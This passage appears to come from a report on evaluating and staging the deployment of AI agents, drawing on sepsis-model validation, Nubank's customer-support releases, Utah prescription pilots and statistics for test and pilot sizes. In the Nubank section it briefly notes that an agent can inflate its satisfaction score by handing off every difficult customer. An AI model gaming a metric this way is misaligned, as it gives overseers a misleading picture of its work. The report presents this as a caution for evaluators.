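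El Arab and colleagues found little direct evidence from live use, mostly from wealthy countries and much of it from radiology. They cite a 2026 review of silent trials, which found that researchers use inconsistent terms and have no formal guidance on how to run or report these trials. A good silent trial doesn't show that patients will benefit, because nobody has acted on the model's output. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials as a step towards randomised trials, not a replacement for them.

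### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted one prediction model although no local evidence of this kind was public. Epic Systems, a health-records software company, developed the model to warn of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked its scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

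The Michigan researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results from several hospital systems and found a similar average of 0.65.

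Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined a correct prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician responded, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A prediction could therefore count as correct even if doctors had already noticed the sepsis. A retailer would make the same mistake if it tested a fraud-detection agent on old records in which staff had already marked the suspicious claims.

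Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals could adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. In Epic's own tests, the new version's AUC was 0.83 to 0.86.

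Epic's second forecast was therefore much better, but each hospital still needed its own trial. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more cases.

### Letting the agent act

After shadow running, the retailer can have the agent draft decisions that take effect only when an employee approves them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests shadow running or approval of this kind for agents that can change records. But staff who see the agent's answer first may lean towards it, so a high approval rate is weaker evidence than agreement between decisions that staff and the agent made separately.

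In a limited release, the agent handles a small share of requests itself. The retailer can now see whether customers send the photograph, whether the balance is right after a partial refund, and who writes again within the week. The release also exposes real people to the agent's failures. If the agent handles 1% of 10,000 monthly requests and gets one in ten wrong, it mishandles about ten requests a month.

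A limited release alone doesn't show whether the agent caused a change. Suppose staff resolved 90% of requests properly in December and the agent resolves 86% in January, when more returns are disputed. The extra disputes could explain the drop. If staff had handled a random half of January's requests and resolved 84%, the retailer would know that the agent had done better. Random assignment works because the season, a policy change or a slow warehouse affects both groups.

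The comparison also helps when the agent's actions change the outcome the retailer is measuring. El Arab and colleagues describe a study in which successful medical models could appear to get worse because clinicians acted on their warnings and prevented the predicted event. Similarly, a refund agent might offer a customer a refund because it predicts she will dispute the payment with her bank. If she doesn't dispute it, the prediction will look wrong in the log. The retailer could estimate how many disputes to expect from a random group of customers handled without the agent.

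Randomising individual requests can fail when the groups affect each other. If the agent sends all its hard cases to the staff who handle the comparison group, those staff will slow down and the agent will look better than it is. The retailer could instead randomise whole teams, each with its own customers and supervisor, but it would then need more cases.

### How many cases a pilot needs

Suppose the current process succeeds 90% of the time and the retailer wants to know if the agent's success rate is as low as 88%. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two success rates. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

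n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With success rates of 90% and 88%, n = 7.84 × 0.1956/0.0004, or about 3,800. The table gives the figures for other drops in the success rate. The times assume 10,000 requests a month, split evenly between the agent and the current process.

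| Success falls from 90% to | Cases in each group | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 1 day |
| 85% | 680 | 4 days |
| 88% | 3,800 | 23 days |
| 89% | 14,700 | 3 months |

If success means that the customer doesn't write again within seven days, each test takes a week longer. When only 1% of requests go to the agent, the very large comparison group slightly reduces the number of agent cases needed, but the retailer still needs about 2,100 to detect a fall in the success rate to 88%. At 100 cases a month, that takes 21 months. One month at 1% is enough to detect a fall to 80%, so the first stage of a release can catch a badly broken agent but not a slightly worse one.

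Assigning whole teams requires a larger pilot because requests within a team tend to have similar results. If each team handles m requests and the correlation between results within a team is ρ, the pilot needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many cases. With 200 requests per team and a correlation of only 0.01, it needs about 3 times as many, or roughly 11,500 cases instead of 3,800.

The retailer will probably look at the results before the pilot ends. If it checks ten times and stops at the first difference that is significant at the 5% level, it has about a 19% chance of finding a difference when there is none. It may accept that risk when deciding whether to halt an agent that seems harmful, since a mistaken halt usually has minor consequences, but it shouldn't use the same rule to declare the agent a success.

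### Why a good pilot can mislead

A pilot can have enough cases and still mislead if its conditions differ from those of the full release. Suppose the retailer gives the agent to its two most enthusiastic teams, and they resolve 94% of requests when the company average is 88%. If those teams already resolved 94% without the agent, it hasn't improved their resolution rate. Randomising use of the agent within the two teams would reveal this, but it still wouldn't show how the agent performs for teams with less experience or more difficult customers.

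Organisations often have good reasons to choose favourable conditions for a limited release. Teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues said they released agents to their own employees first, because errors there do less harm and people can watch the agents more closely. OpenAI found several failures of its long-running model during limited internal use. But employees know what the agent is for and can work around its mistakes, which customers often can't.

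If an engineer restarts the agent whenever it gets stuck and a supervisor reads every message, the retailer's pilot measures how well the agent works with their help. The retailer should record each intervention as a failure unless it plans to keep paying for that help after the pilot.

A short pilot also misses changes that take time to develop, such as a supervisor starting to skim or customers learning which stories work. Extending the pilot from two weeks to two months helps with some of this, but a pilot that runs from April to June still misses the January returns. The retailer could keep a small random group without the agent after the full release so that it can still detect later changes.

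### Stages and stopping rules

The digital bank Nubank has published one of the more detailed accounts of a staged release, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes an agent that answers customers who ask where their bank card is. The first version could only search help pages and transfer the customer to a person. Later versions could check the delivery and order a replacement.

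Nubank used offline evaluations to drop weak versions of its agents, then launched each remaining version to 1% of traffic before expanding it. It monitored satisfaction, errors, hand-offs to people and the share of customers served without a person. An agent can raise its satisfaction score by handing off every difficult customer, so satisfaction has to be read alongside the share served without a person. In A/B tests against earlier versions, satisfaction with the card agent rose by 37 percentage points and the share of customers served without a person rose by 29 points. Satisfaction was still 10 points lower than with expert staff.

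Offline results tracked live ones across versions of this agent. The two versions with the largest offline gains, about 20 to 25 points fewer failures, also had the largest gains in satisfaction, while another version showed almost no gain on either measure. Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong but don't give its value. The correlation also covers only versions good enough to launch, so it can't show whether Nubank rejected any that customers would have liked.

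The relationship did not carry over to Nubank's other agents. A debt agent's offline failures fell by only 3.5 points, yet satisfaction rose by 40 points. For an agent that explains credit limits, failures fell by about 15 points on one check and 11 on another, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. Each agent had its own checks, so a one-point drop in failures doesn't mean the same thing for every agent. A retailer that had measured how test gains affect satisfaction with its refund agent would have to measure this again for a delivery agent.

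Gupta and colleagues name the measures that Nubank watched but not the results that would have stopped a release. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* argues that a limited release needs an explicit stopping condition and a person with the authority to stop it. It also treats any version changed during the release as a new candidate, because the earlier results came from a different agent. The retailer must also be able to return to the old process. The developers of the assistant in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) expanded it by region and language and kept the previous system available throughout the migration.

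The Utah Department of Commerce has set numerical rules for AI systems that renew prescriptions. One company, Legion, must have a physician check its first 250 requests before they reach a pharmacy, and agreement must exceed 98%. Physicians review the next 1,000 after they reach the pharmacy, and agreement must exceed 99% before the company moves to monthly random samples.

The first stage allows at most four disagreements. Under the binomial distribution, a system that physicians would agree with 97% of the time in the long run has about a 13% chance of passing this stage, and a system with a true rate of 99% has about an 11% chance of failing it. The 97% system would almost certainly fail the second stage, but physicians would disagree with about 30 of its 1,000 renewals. A pass becomes impossible at the tenth disagreement, which would come after about 330 renewals at a 3% disagreement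 rate, so stopping there would avoid about two-thirds of the disputed renewals.

Doctronic, another company in the Utah programme, has an agent that handles 192 drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases during its first five months, and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. That agreement rate would not pass Legion's first stage, although a disagreement doesn't prove the agent was wrong. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review.

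The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the pilot after about three months, when a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements to later stages. Because the pilot tested the agent and its reviewers together, it provided little evidence of how safe the agent would be without them.

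### Recording the forecast first

A limited release can also show how well the retailer's tests predict live results, if the retailer records its prediction before it sees the outcome. Otherwise, the retailer can easily misremember a vague hope as an accurate forecast, or pick whichever test happened to match the outcome. The record should include the exact version of the agent, its test score, the predicted live result with a range, and how and when the retailer will measure that result.

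Results also depend on the unit of measurement. At Michigan, the second Epic model had an AUC of 0.82 when Wong and colleagues counted each hospital visit once, but 0.75 when they judged every score by whether sepsis followed within four hours. A retailer that forecasts success per request and then measures it per message could blame the test for a difference caused by the change of unit.

Suppose the retailer has released eight versions of its agent, and their live success rates were 14, 11, 12, 15, 9, 13, 12 and 10 points below their test scores. The average gap is 12 points, with a standard deviation of 2. If the next version scores 92% in the test, the retailer should expect about 80% in live use. With only eight past gaps, the 95% range for the new result is

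80 ± 2.36 × 2 × √(1 + 1/8),

or about 75% to 85%. The test is badly biased but still useful, because the bias is steady. If the gaps had averaged 12 points with a standard deviation of 8, the range would run from about 60% to 100%, and the retailer would learn little from the test about whether to release the agent.

This calculation assumes that the next version resembles the last eight. A new model, grader or set of tools may change the gap. Developers also can't apply one correction to everything they make. Epic's first sepsis model fell well short of its reported AUC, but its model for predicting hospital readmission averaged 0.70 in outside studies, close to the 0.73 that Epic reported.

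If the retailer releases only high-scoring versions, its record will also lack live results for the versions it rejected. It could occasionally release a low-scoring version to 1% of customers, provided the low score comes from something harmless, such as clumsy wording, and staff approve every payment. If that version does as well as the others in live use, the retailer has been rejecting agents for a fault its customers don't mind.

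## Which deployments can be screened in advance

Live trials take weeks or months and expose customers to the agent's mistakes, so the retailer wants to know when it can skip them. Screening means deciding from tests alone whether a deployment can go ahead. Tests usually provide much better evidence for rejecting an agent than for clearing it.

### Rejecting and clearing

Suppose the retailer will tolerate wrongful refunds in 1% of cases, and a candidate agent gets 10 of 100 test cases wrong. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would get 10 or more wrong in fewer than one in ten million such 100-case tests, so the retailer can reject this candidate. If the candidate gets all 100 right, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

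Running more cases narrows that range but doesn't remove the imbalance, because a pass is good evidence only if every part of the test works. The cases have to resemble real ones, the sandbox has to behave like the order system, the grader has to detect bad work, and people have to act as the test assumed. A fault in any of these can hide failures. A failed case needs less support, because someone can read the log, confirm that the agent paid the wrong customer, and judge whether the same thing could happen in real work.

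Rejecting an agent because it failed a test can still be a mistake. The grader may have marked good work as a failure, or the customer may have been simulated badly. Some tests also set traps to provoke failures. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) reports defects in 41.79% of 10,000 turns of test conversations in healthcare and finance, but presents this as the failure rate when the agent faces a trap, not the rate to expect in use. A retailer that rejected every agent that fell into a trap might have no agent left to deploy. Falling into a trap once justifies rejection only if the retailer couldn't tolerate that failure even once.

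The digital bank Nubank uses simulation mainly to reject candidate agents before live testing. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank tried 29 configurations of its card agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. Only candidates that meet a criterion set in advance become eligible for a live A/B test. One model looked promising overall but failed a check on retrieving information in 35.2% of simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model already in use. Engineers revised its instructions instead of rejecting it for failing one check. In the live test, the revised version increased the share of sessions resolved without a request for human support by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction.

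There is less evidence that Nubank's simulation could clear an agent for deployment. Simulated and live scores had a correlation of 0.74 across four versions of an earlier card agent, but with only four points, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about 26% of the time. Automatic graders produced both sets of scores, so the correlation doesn't measure how well the simulation predicted what customers thought. Simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones. The customer wrote at most 50 words in 89% of real conversations, but in only 22% of simulated ones. The simulator made up the tools' responses, so the test left out faults in the bank's own systems.

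### Six questions about the work

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for release criteria that match an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its field and the range of things it can do. A firm can apply this principle by asking six questions about the work it wants to hand over. These questions complement readiness checklists such as the one in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), which covers whether a firm logs the agent's actions, has set acceptance criteria and has chosen which decisions people will review. A firm could meet every item on that checklist and still be planning a deployment that no test can clear.

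If future cases don't resemble the recorded ones, the test measures success on a mix of work the agent won't get. The retailer can correct for a change it knows about. For example, if disputed requests will rise from 20% to 50% of the total, it can count each disputed test case 2.5 times and each simple one 0.625 times. It can't do this for kinds of requests it has never recorded, such as complaints about sofas when it has only sold shoes.

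Screening a deployment in advance depends partly on being able to copy and reset the systems the agent uses. Without a faithful copy, the agent may get answers that don't reflect its own earlier actions, and the retailer can't tell whether a failure came from the agent or the simulator. Without a reset, the retailer can't repeat a failed case under the same conditions to find out.

A deployment is harder to screen in advance when its success can't be judged soon and reliably. If grading is unreliable, the firm may be forecasting the grader's verdicts instead of good work, and when results come late, a new model may replace the agent before anyone can check the forecast. The firm also may not know what success rate to require. For example, Pan and colleagues describe a human-resources agent that was difficult to compare directly with what it replaced, which was a mixture of manual work and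 older software.

Whether a deployment can be screened in advance depends partly on whether its tolerable failure rate is large enough to test for. By the rule of three, a firm needs about 3 divided by that rate in independent, representative cases, all without a failure. When the tolerable rate is very low, a test the firm can afford may show no failures even if the true rate is far higher.

Screening a deployment in advance is more reliable when people will behave much as they did before the release. If customers learn which stories get a refund, or staff stop reading the agent's drafts, the release has made the test out of date, no matter how many old cases it used.

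When mistakes can't be undone, the forecast is no less accurate, but errors in it do more harm. A limited release is also less useful as a remedy, since the first mistake may be permanent. The retailer also needs a larger test. Suppose it can tolerate lasting losses in 0.1% of cases. If it recovers nine of ten wrong payments, it needs about 300 test cases with no wrong payments, but if it can't recover any, it needs about 3,000.

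### Five deployments

The answers depend on both the task and what the agent is allowed to do. In the table, the invoice agent copies amounts and dates from regular suppliers' invoices into an accounts system, and staff approve every payment. The refund agent can pay up to $200 without approval. The coding agent proposes changes, which a maintainer must approve. The medical agent advises the public with no doctor involved, and the research agent runs experiments for days with internet access. The entries are judgements about typical versions of these deployments, not measurements.

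| Question | Invoice data entry | Customer refunds | Code changes under review | Medical advice to the public | Research agent running for days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do recorded cases resemble future ones? | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Can the systems be copied and reset? | Yes | Mostly | Usually | Software yes, patients no | Partly |
| Can success be judged soon and reliably? | Yes | Mostly, within weeks | Function yes, upkeep no | Often not | Rarely |
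| Is the tolerable failure rate testable? | Yes | For small errors | For ordinary bugs | Not for serious harm | Not for serious harm |
| Will people behave much as before? | Yes | No | Reviewers may skim | No | Partly |
| Can mistakes be undone? | Yes, before payment | Sometimes | Usually, before release | Often not | Sometimes not |
| What can tests do? | Clear it alone | Reject, then live trials | Reject, then live trials | Only reject | Only reject |

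The firm can approve the invoice agent on tests alone because staff have already entered thousands of similar invoices, which provide both the test cases and the correct answers. Like an engineer's validation, the approval covers only the tested version and the kinds of invoice in the test. It would no longer hold if the firm let the agent pay the invoices, because suppliers would then have a reason to try wording that gets a bill paid twice, and the firm might not get the money back.

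For refunds and code, tests can rule out weak agents, but they leave uncertainty about how people will behave. The retailer needs a live trial to learn how customers respond to the agent's decisions, and a software firm needs one to learn whether maintainers keep reading the agent's code carefully. The risk of both trials is acceptable because most single mistakes are small or reversible.

Neither tests nor a trial of ordinary size can show that serious harm is rare enough in the last two deployments. A trial could still measure whether the medical agent helps patients on average, or how often the research agent finishes its work. But the firm has to limit serious harm with measures outside the agent, such as a doctor's approval or a block on sending data out of the company.

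A firm can sometimes make a deployment suitable for screening by changing it. If the retailer holds every refund for 24 hours and lets staff cancel it, more mistakes become reversible. If it gives the agent only requests that include an order number and a photograph, future cases will more closely resemble the recorded ones. These changes slow refunds and automate less of the work than the retailer hoped, but they make its tests a better guide to how the agent will perform.

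### Counting cases for invoices and medical advice

Suppose the accounts department can tolerate mistakes in 1% of invoices, since staff correct most of them before payment. The agent would need to process about 300 test invoices without a mistake, assuming that the invoices are independent and representative. Staff may have entered some of the old invoices wrongly, so someone should check each case where the agent and the record disagree.

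Requiring a perfect run on 300 invoices would reject many good agents. An agent that errs on 0.3% of invoices is well within the limit, but it would pass that test only 41% of the time. If the department instead ran 775 invoices and allowed up to three mistakes, the same agent would pass 79% of the time, while an agent with a 1% error rate would still pass only about 5% of the time. The larger test takes little extra work because old invoices are plentiful and their answers are known.

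If the tolerable rate of dangerous advice from the medical agent is 1 in 100,000 conversations, a test would need about 300,000 conversations with no dangerous advice to show that the agent meets it. If a doctor took five minutes to judge each conversation, checking them all would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. An automatic grader would be faster, but it would have to detect a kind of error that it might never have encountered.

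Simulated patients could supply the 300,000 conversations, but not the representative cases that the calculation assumes. In the British study of medical advice, results with simulated patients didn't predict which conditions real participants would fail to name. The firm could use real patients instead, but if the system gave dangerous advice at the tolerable rate, the firm should expect three of them to receive it during the test. Some patients would never report the outcome, so a test that recorded no dangerous advice might still have missed some.

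Agents that do varied work rarely get through a long test without a failure. The firm fixes or plans for the failures it has seen, and then wants to know how likely the next case is to bring a new kind. The classic Good–Turing estimate is

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of cases.

If 1,000 test requests produced 12 kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance that the next request produces a new kind is about 1.2%. Many one-off failures suggest that many other kinds haven't yet appeared.

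Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on this chance in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. The guarantee still holds if testers check the limit after every case and stop when it is low enough. The researchers tried the method on 4,961 recorded sessions of coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. The limit fell below 10%, with 95% confidence, after an average of 3,045 sessions. The rule of three can rule out an overall failure rate above 10% after only about 30 cases, but only if none of them fail, which is unlikely for a coding agent with that many kinds of failure.

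To reduce careful labelling, Li and colleagues also used an imperfect automatic grader for most sessions and corrected for its errors. This cut the number of careful checks to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. If a research agent's runs lasted three days each and its failures were as varied, even the 3,045 runs needed without the grader would take 25 years of agent time.

The guarantee holds only if test cases are drawn from the same mix as future work, or from a mix that differs in a known way. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues drew sessions at random from the same collection whose unseen failures they were estimating. This tested the statistical method, but not whether earlier coding sessions resemble later ones.

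### READY and the amount of human review

A firm may not need the agent to be reliable by itself if people handle the cases it is likely to get wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to find the cheapest level of human oversight that meets a reliability target. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. In the version they tested, the agent finishes a case and states how confident it is. The firm accepts the result if the confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

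R = ca + (1 − c)h,

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a the success rate among those cases, and h the success rate of human review.

The firm chooses the threshold on one set of cases, then tests it unchanged on another set. The arrangement qualifies if the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound for R is at least the target.

Chatrath and colleagues tried READY with 16 agents on 750 audits of old patient records, split equally between the two sets. One audit asked whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. They set a target of 76% accuracy and assumed that human reviewers would be right 90% of the time. Alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the first set right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. For GPT-5.4 to qualify, people had to review 39.2% of cases, compared with only 29.6% for Sonnet 5, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better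 predicted its mistakes.

For Sonnet 5, the firm would accept 70.4% of cases without review, and about 83.8% of those were right. The estimated reliability is therefore 0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.9, or about 85.6%. This is well above the target, partly because an agent that states only a few confidence levels gives the firm only a few thresholds to choose from. Two other agents were equally accurate, but for the same reason, the one with the better confidence signal needed almost twice as much review at this target. A firm should therefore compare agents at several targets.

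The held-out test rejected one arrangement that looked good enough. With GLM-5.2, people would have reviewed only 10.9% of cases, and the estimated reliability was 76.2%. But the lower limit of that estimate was 72.5%, which was too low to qualify. The other 15 agents qualified, although one did so only because it sent every case to a person.

Nobody reviewed the cases for the study, so most of these results depend heavily on the assumed 90% review success rate. Chatrath and colleagues report the lowest rate at which each arrangement would still qualify. If reviewers were right only 75% of the time and the thresholds stayed the same, five of the 15 would qualify, including Sonnet 5 but not GPT-5.4. Cases sent for review may also be harder than average, and reviewers may become less careful over time.

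The study also used a modest target, which allows almost one audit in four to be wrong. At a target of 85%, every agent needed people to review more than 90% of cases, which would save little work. Chatrath and colleagues didn't check any of the arrangements in live use. READY works well for setting review levels for work like invoice entry, where the firm can measure the reviewers' accuracy beforehand. It is harder to apply to a refund conversation where staff step in halfway, because their help changes what happens next and the firm can't learn the result from old runs.

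### Matching capabilities to tasks

Capability profiles address the earlier decision of which tasks are worth trying to automate. They build on a method from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) that rates how much each test question demands of each ability, usually from 0 to 5. A model's level of each ability is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. The original set of questions has 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026).

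Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, apply this idea to jobs. They used 19,535 benchmark questions to estimate eight broad abilities, such as language, planning and social understanding, for six AI models. Separately, 410 employees in six kinds of occupation chose the most important activities in their work and divided 100 points among the abilities each activity needs. The suitability score S combines the two:

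ln S = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₈c₈,

where each c is the model's ability on a logarithmic scale and each w is the share of importance that employees gave to it.

Suppose handling refunds depends equally on language and planning. A model that scores 4 for language and 2 for planning gets a suitability score of 3, the average of the two, and so does a model that scores 3 for both. If the work requires a planning score of at least 2.5, the first model will often fail despite having the same suitability score as the second. The suitability score doesn't account for such minimums because employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the work requires. Prunty and colleagues therefore treat the scores as comparisons between models, not as chances of success.

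Even with measured demands, the profiles would be a weak basis for clearing an agent that must be highly reliable. In their statistical model, lowering all of a task's demands by one level adds 1 to the log-odds of success. Raising the chance of success from 50% to 99% therefore requires lowering them by about 4.6 levels (ln 99), almost the whole scale.

In a simulation, the method ranked agents' suitability fairly accurately. Prunty and colleagues invented 20 agents with known abilities, generated their test results and estimated their suitability from those results. The estimated and true suitability rankings had a correlation of 0.91. But the same statistical model generated and analysed the data, so the result doesn't show that the statistical model fits real AI models or real work.

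With the real models, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 work activities and Gemini 3 Flash came second. A retailer would have received nearly the same advice for refunds as for data analysis, which was to use the strongest model. The questions were mostly text and involved little long-range planning or tool use. The researchers also profiled the models without the software that turns them into agents.

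Prunty and colleagues haven't compared the scores with results from deployed systems, and they recommend using the scores to choose candidates for a pilot. They also note that a model may do a task differently from a person. Human programmers rely heavily on planning, for example, while a model may produce the same code by recognising a familiar pattern. An employee's account of what the work requires could then be accurate for people but misleading about the agent, and only results from deployments can show where.
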